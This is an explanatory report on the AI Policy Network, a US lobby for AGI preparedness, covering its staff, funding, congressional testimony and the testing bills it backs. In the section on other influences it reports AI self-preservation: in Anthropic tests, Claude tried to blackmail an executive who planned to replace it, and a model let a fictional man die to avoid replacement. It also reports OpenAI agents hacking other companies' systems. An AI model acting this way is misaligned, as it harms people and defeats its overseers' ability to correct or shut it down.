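# The AI Policy Network: bipartisan lobbying for AGI preparedness

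## Who founded the AI Policy Network, who works for it and who pays for it?

The AI Policy Network (AIPN) is an American nonprofit that lobbies Congress and the executive branch to prepare for artificial intelligence that is as capable as people or far more capable. Daniel Colson, who previously worked at a financial technology company, founded it and is its executive director. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, is its president and leads its dealings with Congress. AIPN has a handful of staff, several hired lobbyists and a 2025 budget of a little over $1 million.

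Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary a good deal. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly everything. AIPN worries most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, direct or shut down an advanced system. In *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 appeal for donations, AIPN's chief operating officer, Jeff Starr, gave the group's own account of how it differs from most other AI lobbies. He said it raises AGI and loss of control directly with lawmakers and spends less time on "current harms", the damage that existing AI products do.

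AIPN calls its cause "AGI preparedness", which covers more than safety rules. Beall (2025) divided the work into protecting, promoting and preparing in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk from May of that year. Protecting meant deterrence and export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China and other countries. Promoting meant getting the armed forces to use AI. Preparing meant openness between AI companies and the government, and diplomacy with China. This agenda could appeal to both defence hawks and people frightened of superintelligence. Beall thought the country might have only three years, and he did not rule out nationalisation.

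### Two organisations with one founder

AIPN is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code, which means it can lobby without a set limit but donations to it are not tax-deductible. Donations to a 501(c)(3), an ordinary charity, can be tax-deductible, but the charity may do only limited lobbying. People who want to do both research and lobbying on the same subject therefore often run one of each, as Colson does. His charity, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), polls American voters on AI with commercial polling firms and publishes policy research. In its biography of Colson, AIPI describes him as founder and executive director of both organizations and says they are separate.

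AIPN and AIPI are legally separate, but they share leaders and much of their purpose. Starr wrote in 2025 that AIPI supports AIPN's efforts as well as running its polls. The tax rules allow this overlap because they treat an attempt to influence legislation as lobbying, but a dinner at which a researcher explains superintelligence to a senator can count as education if no bill is discussed. In its 2026 appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site AIPN had also used, AIPI listed educating federal lawmakers first among its activities, in nearly the same words AIPN had used about itself the year before. AIPI also claimed Beall's June 2025 testimony to Congress as one of its achievements, although he testified as an officer of AIPN.

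AIPN gives no founding date in its appeal or its lobbying filings. The firmest early date is 15 April 2025, when its registration with Congress as an employer of lobbyists took effect. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which records AIPN as a client of the Washington firm, carries the same date and gives AIPN's address as Dover, Delaware. The address is consistent with incorporation in Delaware but does not show when that happened. AIPN was active by 2024, since Starr wrote during 2025 that it had held more than two dozen private events with key members of Congress "over the past year", most of them dinners and each lasting one to three hours.

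In the summer of 2026, Chartwell Strategy Group, another Washington firm, registered as a federal lobbyist for a client called AI Policy Network Action, effective 1 August. The client's stated purpose is to support policies that help America prepare for AI systems, which is essentially AIPN's purpose too. It is unclear from the registration how the two groups are related, or why AIPN, which can already lobby freely, would want a second organization.

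### The staff

Colson co-founded Reserve, a financial technology company, before he turned to AI policy. According to his AIPI biography, Reserve's backers included the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, one of the companies AIPN wants Congress to watch more closely.

In the 2025 appeal, Starr listed four colleagues. Two were Colson and Beall. The third, Daniel Eth, produced the educational material. He has a doctorate in materials science and had worked on AI governance at Oxford. He researches the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The fourth, listed only as "Thomas", guided policy and legislative strategy. He is Thomas Larsen. Starr identified him as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and Larsen is its only author named Thomas. Larsen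 had co-founded the Center for AI Policy, an earlier advocacy group, and done safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations concerned with superintelligence.

AIPI's appeal a year later lists a bigger team. Beall's title had changed from "President of Government Affairs" to "President", and Eth had become director of strategy. Peter Wildeford had joined as head of policy. He had co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and ranks among the top forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people compete to predict events. Min Goodman-Cheng, the new director of communications, had spent five years on Capitol Hill, most recently with the Senate Banking Committee under its Democratic chairman, Sherrod Brown. Philip Wieczorek had joined as an associate.

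Larsen is missing from the 2026 list. The list is AIPI's, so his absence alone does not prove he left AIPN, but someone else now has the policy job there too. *Peter Wildeford*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Wildeford as AIPN's head of policy.

### Beall's career and the Gladstone report

Beall made his name in Washington at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office that worked to bring AI into military use. Accounts of his rank there differ slightly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall* describes him as the center's first director of AI strategy and policy. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Mark Beall, Jr*, describes him as the "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director" at the center, and he told a reporter in 2024 that he had been head of AI policy at the Department of Defense. The narrowest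 version, a directorship inside one Pentagon office, is the safest. AIPI adds that he advised seven secretaries of defense. He also ran Amazon Web Services' cloud computing program for the defense industry, and he was co-founder and chief executive of Gladstone AI, a consulting firm.

Many people in AI policy had heard of Beall through Gladstone before AIPN existed. In October 2022, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation commissioned the firm to study the risks of advanced AI. The bureau paid $250,000, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*. Beall wrote the report with the firm's other founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, after the team had spoken with more than 200 officials, experts and employees of leading AI companies. The report came out in March 2024.

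The three men wanted a new federal agency that would license the training and release of the most advanced models, and a law against training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. They also wanted tighter controls on AI chips and more public money for safety research, and they urged the government to consider a ban on publishing powerful models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. A government office had paid for the study, but its proposals were not government policy.

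Critics responded quickly, mostly on social media. William Falcon, who runs the open-source AI company Lightning AI, called the idea that open models could cause human extinction "very silly" and thought that any danger was more likely to come from closed models. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but pointed to a post that he said summed up his view. The reporter took this to mean that the interviews were an unscientific survey. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, noted that Edouard Harris had once shown interest in the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips.

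The strongest of these objections is about method. Because the researchers chose whom to talk to, their two hundred conversations can show that some insiders are worried but not how common the worry is. The other objections are weaker. An author's taste in thought experiments has no bearing on whether licensing is a good idea, and Falcon and Gomez both led companies that a licensing law might have covered.

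Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out. On the day of its release, he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he told VentureBeat was, to his knowledge, the first AI safety super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Beall founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant with roots in the early Tea Party movement, and they presented it as bipartisan. Beall said they had initial funding and would raise millions of dollars over the following weeks and months for a national voter education campaign.

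VentureBeat's reporter found it strange that a political committee should appear on the same day as a supposedly neutral government study. Jeremie Harris answered that the PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no say in the timing. Even so, a man who had helped write the plan immediately began raising money to promote the cause. He told the reporter that Gladstone had done its academic part and that "now, the real work begins", meaning getting a first law through Congress.

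The super PAC's later activities are hard to trace. It is not in the later biographies of Beall published by AIPN, AIPI, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Security and Technology, though AIPN's includes his advice to another group, the American Security Fund. At AIPN he pursued the same cause by talking to lawmakers in private instead of campaigning among voters.

### The hired lobbyists

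Few of AIPN's staff have worked in Congress, so the group pays outside advisers who have. In 2025 Starr named the Vogel Group as AIPN's adviser on political and legislative strategy. The firm also arranged contacts with policymakers and helped manage the lobbying. Two other firms handled legal compliance and accounts.

Skyline Capitol registered an all-Republican team that April. Its most prominent member was Chris Stewart, a congressman from Utah until 2023. It also included Clay White, Stewart's former chief of staff, and Liam Anderson, who had worked for three Republican congressmen and for Alex Azar, health secretary in the first Trump administration. In language unusual for a lobbying form, Skyline described the task as raising awareness of advanced AI, including "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

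By the second quarter of 2026 the team had grown and included Democrats. AIPN's own *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Starr signed in July, lists the same seven people under defence, trade, the federal budget and science.

| Lobbyist | Earlier posts | Party of those offices |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Stewart | Member of Congress, 2013–2023 | Republican |
| Drew Ferguson | Member of Congress, 2017–2025 | Republican |
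| Clay White | Chief of staff to Stewart; aide to Jason Chaffetz | Republican |
| Liam Anderson | Aide to Stewart, Mike Garcia, Mike Gallagher and Alex Azar | Republican |
| Shaun Taylor | Deputy chief of staff to Pat Fallon | Republican |
| Ethan Saxon | Chief of staff to Mikie Sherrill; deputy chief of staff to Richard Blumenthal | Democratic |
| Carrie Adams | Communications director to John Fetterman; digital director to Nancy Pelosi | Democratic |

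Five of the seven are Republicans by background, including both former members of Congress. Such hiring is ordinary while Republicans control both chambers and the White House. Starr said in 2025 that AIPN's meetings were split about evenly between the parties, but the group has paid for more access to Republicans than to Democrats, which makes the word "bipartisan" somewhat less accurate.

Stewart has also chaired a new AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, since October 2025, according to *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). This second post may matter as much as his old seat. It put a paid AIPN lobbyist at the head of a team developing AI policy for the president's allies.

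None of the staff from the fundraising appeals is among the seven listed lobbyists, not even Beall, whose job is to deal with Congress. This may be within the rules, because federal law requires a group to list an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time for the group on lobbying over a three-month period. Talks that don't concern a particular law or policy decision might not count. The list therefore shows whom AIPN pays to lobby in the legal sense, but omits some of the people who try to persuade Congress on its behalf.

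### The money

Starr estimated that AIPN needed a total of $1.17 million for 2025. Over the previous 12 months the group had received $629,000 and had pledges for another $125,000, all of it from individuals, which he said left a gap of $412,000. About 65% of new donations would go to core staff, 20% to outside lobbying firms, and the rest to legal work, travel, finance and small offices in Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area. He asked for $100,000 through Manifund, and one donor, Jesse Richardson, gave the full amount. Richardson wrote that the political side of AI safety was undervalued and underfunded.

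Only part of this spending appears in the federal lobbying reports. Legis1, a site that covers lobbying disclosures, found that AIPN had reported $264,000 of its own lobbying expenses by the end of September 2025, including $124,000 in the third quarter. AIPN registered only in April, so the other $140,000 must be from the second quarter. The $264,000 total is less than 25% of the year's budget.

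Legis1 gave a higher total of $349,000 by adding $85,000 in fees that Skyline Capitol had reported. That sum probably counts the fees twice, so the lower figure is the better one to use. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to report everything it spends on lobbying, including payments to outside firms, and each firm reports the same payments as income. AIPN's 2026 report includes Skyline's three lobbyists alongside the others, which fits this practice.

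Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists Skyline's fees for all of 2025 as $130,000, so about $45,000 was for the last quarter. By comparison, Bloomberg Law reported that Washington's lobbying firms took in more than $53 million for AI-related work in the first three months of 2026.

The charity, AIPI, has more money than the lobby and is growing faster. It spent $1.12 million in 2025 and set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026. When it published its 2026 appeal, it had about $1.8 million and needed to raise roughly $2 million more. A little over half of the budget was for core staff, and a quarter was for polling, research and events.

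Most of the income that AIPI has itemised traces back to Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations concerned with the long-term future, made recommendations on his behalf in its 2025 round. Twelve evaluators took part, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. AIPI's award was $1,635,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Policy Institute*, a copy of the fund's record. The wiki's *General support of The AI Policy Institute* records $142,000 from the same source the year before. In both years the money went through another charity, the Hack Foundation.

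In its 2026 appeal, AIPI reported receiving about $2.3 million from the fund over the previous 12 months, but it itemised only two grants, of $200,000 and $1.435 million. These total $1.635 million, which matches the grant record exactly but leaves about $665,000 undocumented. The $2.3 million may include gifts from individuals, although AIPI described those as additional.

Much less is on the public record about AIPN's own donors. Richardson, a publicly named donor, gave in response to the 2025 appeal. AIPN has not named the people behind the $754,000 it had already received or been promised by then, and the law does not require it to. As a 501(c)(4), it must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, but the public copy omits donors' names. The phrase "individual donors" rules out companies and foundations, but does not show whether the donors hold shares in AI companies, work for them or compete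 with them. Skyline Capitol's registration adds only a little. Skyline had to list any other organisation that both pays more than $5,000 a quarter towards the lobbying and helps to direct it, and it listed none. A donor who left the direction to AIPN would not appear there, however large the gift.

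## What did Mark Beall tell Congress in June 2025, and did it change minds?

AIPN's best-documented attempt to persuade Congress came on 25 June 2025, when Beall testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with China. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened the hearing by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", but Beall argued that leading would not be enough.

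The other two witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, and Jack Clark, a co-founder and head of policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The transcript, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers about 100 minutes of speeches and questions.

### Two races and three tasks

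Beall told the committee that the United States was in two races. One is the contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he described as an ancient game with new pieces. The other is the race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time", with China not really the opponent. He said the world could face a crisis if any country built superintelligence today, especially a hostile one. In the wrong hands and without guardrails, such systems might destroy electricity grids, develop incurable viruses or empty every bank account in the world.

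Beall relied mostly on authority for evidence. He said that prize-winning scientists had warned that people might lose control of very advanced AI, and that some of the people building it were buying remote bunkers. Neither point explains how people would lose control. Beall described a mechanism only later, when a member asked him about it.

Beall proposed the same "protect, promote and prepare" programme he had set out in May. He wanted to stop the Chinese military from buying, stealing or downloading American technology. He also called for deregulation, sales of American AI to allies, and faster adoption of AI by soldiers and intelligence officers. Few members of a China committee would object to these proposals.

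Beall's call to prepare was the unusual part of his testimony, and it included two requests. He wanted Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and for their usefulness as weapons, so that members would have data to act on. He also wanted the government to consider a narrow dialogue with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent. He said he was not suggesting that America send Beijing "Facebook friend requests", and that any understanding would depend on each side being able to verify what the other was doing.

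He had been blunter elsewhere. In his written statement to the committee, Beall (2025) wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the country might need a treaty. In the May talk, to an audience that included AI engineers, he went further, saying that the United States probably needed a "grand bargain" with China and that export controls were perhaps already too late. At the hearing he dropped the word "treaty" and made even a conversation conditional on an emergency. But he was more concrete there about what Congress should do, proposing a classified testing programme that was not in the written statement.

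Lobbyists normally tone down some of their views before a hawkish committee. But this makes the members' reactions harder to interpret, because those who seemed to agree with Beall at the hearing had heard the mildest version of his views on China.

### His answers on chips, open models and the red line

Moolenaar asked how important it was to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips illegally. Beall called it perhaps one of the most critical national security issues of the time. He had already told the committee that smugglers took an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. He attributed the figure to a report by two think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

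The figure is reasonable but less certain than Beall made it sound. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers used a statistical model that extrapolates from known cases, and they warned readers not to treat the result as a count of confirmed smuggling. Beall said "estimated" in his opening speech, but when he answered Moolenaar, he stated flatly that over 100,000 chips had reached China.

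The $2 billion is harder to support. CNAS's summary of the study gives no total value, but it describes a $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips. That is $50,000 a chip, so 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion at that price.

Later work supports his broader point that smuggling is extensive. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI also estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

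Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked about espionage and leaked models, and Beall used his answer to name two more gaps. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips through cloud services without importing them, and he recommended a bill to stop this. Openly published models were the harder problem. Once an American company releases a model's weights, he said, Chinese developers can download them and run them on chips they already have, which undermines the chip controls. He wanted Congress to decide how capable a model must be before publishing it becomes unacceptable, but did not propose a threshold.

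Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research and where the "red line" lay. Beall answered that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and do not really understand how they work. He said the danger of losing control starts once a system can build its own successors, and that the government has to be involved in testing at that point. This was the most useful thing he said about superintelligence that morning, because it replaced a vague fear with an event that someone could watch for.

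He also discussed risks other than AGI. Asked about international rules, he named AI's effect on the nuclear balance first, then the spread of autonomous weapons, then superintelligence, before time ran out. In the last exchange of the hearing, about jobs, he worried that people would become not just unemployed but "unemployable". He thought the promise of a digital utopia on a universal basic income could end in the gulag.

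### Can a country speed up and be careful at once?

Beall's framework depends on keeping the two races separate, so that America can compete with China at full speed and still be careful about superintelligence. Mahnken doubted that the country could worry so much without slowing down. He feared that it would "take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it. When Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, Mahnken replied, "Absolutely." He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk, but he offered no evidence.

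Clark denied that there was a conflict, at least so far. People buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, he said, and trustworthy AI would likewise sell better. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less convincing for a danger that appears only in much more powerful systems, or inside a company before it has sold anything. Clark was less sure later in the hearing, when Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark said the question showed how hard it was to weigh safety against moving as quickly as possible, and that it was too early to decide.

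Beall gave a different answer at the end of a reply about state AI laws. He argued that relative speed is what matters, so if the United States slows China down with export controls, it can keep its lead without going as fast as possible.

The argument allows for some caution, but how much depends on the size of the lead. In his written answers that September, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) put the lead at about six months, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had temporarily cut it from 18. At the hearing he had said that checking one outside model for hidden malicious behaviour would take an Anthropic team about a month. A six-month lead leaves time for tests like that, but not for a pause of several years unless China pauses too.

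A deeper problem is that the two races use the same chips, models and companies. An American company that automates its research to get ahead commercially is moving toward Beall's red line, and being ahead of China does not make the resulting system controllable. His framework therefore works only if someone can tell when ordinary competition is about to become dangerous, and then stop it. The classified tests might provide the warning, but Beall did not ask Congress to give anyone the power to stop it.

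Critics who worry about superintelligence made related complaints. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked the two-race framing a lot. But he thought that if anyone reached superintelligence, everyone would lose by default, and he noted that Beall still talked about spreading American AI around the world. Mowshowitz also objected to Mahnken's picture of China as a "fast follower". If China copies whatever America does, he argued, then it will speed up when America does.

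A year later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, who had guided AIPN's legislative strategy, was a researcher there. Like Beall, the group accepted that superintelligence was coming, but it reached the opposite conclusion about how fast to develop it.

Others doubt the whole premise. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complained that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life, and that the excitement made him suspicious. He was not writing about Beall, but the point applies. In May, Beall had treated AGI and superintelligence as the same goal, and by June he was talking mainly about superintelligence. It is hard to know when to be careful if the goal keeps changing. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*,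 dismissed the argument about China as a "canard".

### What the members took from it

Several members sounded alarmed, but some of them were already alarmed before the hearing. In his opening statement, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, warned of AI breaking loose from human control, and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. He did this before Beall spoke, so the testimony cannot have prompted it, although earlier private conversations might have. Moran also brought up automated research himself before Beall called it the red line.

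The best public evidence that Beall influenced anyone comes from Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat. She told him that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. She then asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether an AI could become an independent power that every country would have to deal with. Beall used the word "existential" repeatedly in his written statement but not in his speech, which suggests that Tokuda or her staff had read the statement. She had no time left for an answer and asked for one in writing. Clark later answered two other members' questions but not hers, and no written reply from Beall appears to be public.

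Other members took the testimony as a reason to go faster. Johnson said it had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, then concluded that America had to win. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country with superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, and wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He treated superintelligence as something to win, although Beall had presented it as a danger to everyone. Moran listed Beall's recommendations a few minutes after hearing them. He included cloud access and open models, which both concern China, but left out the classified tests and the dialogue with Beijing.

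Some of the press coverage was equally selective. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quotes Beall only on nuclear power. He thought overregulation of it had badly hurt the country, and that sensible rules now could prevent the same mistake with AI. The article doesn't mention his warning about superintelligence. This is a risk of a message meant to appeal to both hawks and people worried about AI, since each group can accept only the part it already believed.

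The most favourable independent assessment came from the AI newsletter Transformer. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, published the same week, described a level of awareness among lawmakers "that would have been unthinkable just months ago". It said the questions came from people who seemed to understand the technology, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking and recalled a similar burst of interest in spring 2023. It did not credit AIPN with the change. Peter Wildeford was more enthusiastic and called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held, but he later became AIPN's head of policy.

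### Private dinners and the claim to credit

AIPN does most of its persuading in private, at its two dozen or more dinners and other events. Starr said that members of both parties had been receptive, though some much more than others. His one specific example was Beall's briefing on superintelligence to the House Democratic Caucus. Ted Lieu, the caucus's vice chair, shared Beall's post about it.

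These events show that AIPN has access, which is not easy to get, but they do not show that anyone changed their mind. A member who gives up an evening to hear about superintelligence is probably already curious about it, and AIPN has not published any record of what its guests thought before and after.

AIPI claimed much more in its 2026 appeal on Manifund. It said that hardly anyone on Capitol Hill was talking about AGI or loss of control when 2025 began, and that more than 30 members had since publicly engaged with these subjects without dismissing or disparaging them. AIPI claimed "substantial credit" for a sizable portion of the shift. It called Beall's testimony one turning point and quoted Transformer's praise for the hearing in support.

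That quotation is good evidence of a shift, but it doesn't show who caused it. The count of members is also weaker evidence than it looks, because "non-dismissive" is a low bar and 30 members are less than 6% of Congress. The appeal doesn't list the members, so nobody can check whether each one first spoke up before or after meeting AIPN. Without that check, "substantial credit" is only AIPN's own estimate of its influence, made while raising money. The estimate might be right, particularly for a handful of members, but the public evidence shows only that Beall got a respectful hearing for an unfamiliar idea and that at least one member repeated it back to him.

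### What else could have changed their minds?

Two tests by Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave members more vivid reasons to worry than Beall's bunkers. In one recent test, its Claude model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark described the experiment to the committee, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether his own computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to worry, because companies publish this sort of research. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said. Krishnamoorthi raised the other test, in which a model let a fictional man die to avoid being replaced.

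Concern about AI was also growing outside the committee. Transformer noted that Senator Chris Murphy, the former transport secretary Pete Buttigieg and the founders of Axios had all recently published warnings about it. Beall may have been adding to a shift that had already begun.

Beall continued his advocacy by co-writing a New York Post article that called for guardrails on superintelligence. He also joined the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra for a panel, *Approaching the National Security Implications of Artificial General Intelligence*. The organisers advertised opening remarks by Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican.

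In April 2026 Beall returned to the House for an Oversight subcommittee roundtable. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an Associated Press article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes openly frightened members. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". The article connects much of the anxiety to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because of its hacking ability. This time the members raised the existential questions. The article's only mention of Beall's remarks is a warning that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security problems.

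Loss of control stopped being hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) blamed badly designed experiments at AI companies for attacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not been released to the public, so rules about product releases would not have covered them. Beall had asked for government tests of this kind of risk a year earlier. The incidents provided evidence that his argument had lacked, but they also gave members of Congress a reason to worry regardless of his testimony.

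Another advocate, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026), cited the OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosures in an open letter to Congress on 29 July as proof that voluntary commitments were not enough. That September, Barrett heard his neighbours raise Beall's red line at a congresswoman's coffee morning in suburban New Jersey. They had been reading about the July attack in the news, and they asked about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world.

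By then, the heads of the AI companies were making the same case to much bigger audiences. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN Security Council in September that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Barrett thinks executives use such warnings to distract people from their own responsibility. Whatever the motive, a warning from the head of an AI company probably has a wider effect than a dinner with a lobbyist.

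The events of 2026 came too late to explain what members said in June 2025, when AIPN's influence is most plausible, but they help show what followed. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His bill shows how much the debate in Congress had changed, but it is poor evidence for AIPN's influence, because Beall had asked for tests, a conversation with China and a good deal of acceleration rather than a ban.

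## What does it ask Congress to do?

AIPN asks Congress for much less than a ban on superintelligence. By mid-2026 it was lobbying on 18 named bills, plus the annual defence bill and the federal budget. Eight of the 18 deal with chips and export controls. The most ambitious of the 18 is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make companies submit their most powerful systems to government tests.

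The list comes from AIPN's quarterly lobbying reports, which name the bills it lobbied on but not whether it supported or opposed them. Evidence of support therefore has to come from AIPN's own statements. Beall endorsed two of the chip bills by name at the June 2025 hearing. In the 2025 appeal, Starr said AIPN lobbied for security policies for datacentres and transparency requirements, but he named no bills. The budget entries in the reports read like requests. For most of the other bills, AIPN's support is a reasonable guess based on its aims.

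### From "awareness" to named bills

When Skyline Capitol registered as AIPN's lobbyist in April 2025, it listed its task as raising awareness of advanced AI and named no bills. By the end of September, AIPN had a list of subjects that, according to Legis1, included testing advanced systems, stopping dangerous models from spreading, preparing defence and intelligence agencies, and rules on antitrust and liability.

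AIPN's *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter of 2026 names 14 bills. It also lists funding for research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and control (containing them if they don't). The *Lobbying Report* for the second quarter adds the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act, the CREATE AI Act, and the House and Senate versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. It also moves the spending requests to the 2027 budget. This list ends in June, before the July attacks by OpenAI's agents and the White House's September agreement with AI companies.

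None of the named bills obviously continues the earlier proposals on antitrust and liability. Liability is the bigger loss, because it would make AI companies pay for damage they cause, and few of the bills on the 2026 list would cost those companies much.

### Beall's testing programme and the Hawley bill

On 29 September 2025, three months after Beall asked Congress for classified tests, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create similar tests. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up classified tests of how likely an advanced system is to cause various kinds of harm. The first two harms it lists are Beall's two risks, loss of control and weaponisation.

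The bill covers any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is covered as soon as it takes steps to start such a training run. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it.

Each developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over whatever the secretary needed for it, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and design details. The department would use red teams, testers who attack a system as a skilled enemy would, and bring in independent assessors where feasible. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks they found. A developer that refused to take part, or anyone who released a system (including by publishing its weights) without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

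However, the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part and handed over its materials could apparently release a system that had done badly in the tests. The bill also doesn't specify whether a company may release a system during testing. The programme would mainly produce information for Congress. Within 360 days the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including possible licensing rules, and then update the plan every year. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

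Beall had asked for less at the hearing, where he named no agency and did not propose compulsory participation, a ban on release or a fine. The bill also covers civil liberties, competition and jobs. It defines loss of control so broadly that a system qualifies if it "behaves contrary to its instruction", which would include many ordinary chatbot errors.

The two also differ over which systems matter. Beall's red line was AI that can build its own successors. The bill instead sets a threshold of computing power, which officials can estimate before anyone knows what a system can do. But a developer with a more efficient method might cross Beall's line while staying under the bill's threshold. The secretary would have to report on automated AI development, but only in systems that use enough computing power to be in the programme.

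The resemblance does not show that AIPN shaped the bill. Clark asked the same committee for more federal testing on the same morning, and the idea was already common among people who worry about advanced AI. AIPN has had a connection to the sponsor's office through Ethan Saxon, one of its lobbyists in 2026, who was once Blumenthal's deputy chief of staff, but there is no public evidence that the group supplied any of the text.

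AIPN also lobbies on two milder bills about AI testing. The VET AI Act would establish guidelines for outside audits, and the TEST AI Act concerns federal facilities for testing AI. AIPN's budget requests also include "codifying and funding" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models with companies' consent. Codifying CAISI would give it a basis in law, so a future commerce secretary could not simply close it. AIPN's reports give no dollar figure for this request.

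A separate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would codify CAISI and have it develop voluntary standards. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, reintroduced it in February 2026, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). If Congress passed everything AIPN seems to want, there would be two federal testers, one at Energy with compulsory powers and one at Commerce without them. That might work, since CAISI could develop the tests that Energy then required, but the Hawley bill doesn't mention CAISI.

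### Is compulsory testing worth the trouble?

The Hawley bill immediately ran into the White House's general objection to AI regulation. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) notes the administration's warnings that such rules could hamper innovation and competition with China. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on an industrial security blog, argues more specifically that a duty to hand over information, backed by fines, is already regulation in practice and would grow into more. This is accurate, though hardly hidden, because the bill itself orders a plan for permanent oversight.

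The cost to companies is probably small compared with the cost of training a system above the threshold. The cost to the government is a bigger problem. According to the blog, the bill provides no new funding, although classified tests by expert attackers would be expensive. AIPN's budget requests name CAISI and safety research, but not this programme.

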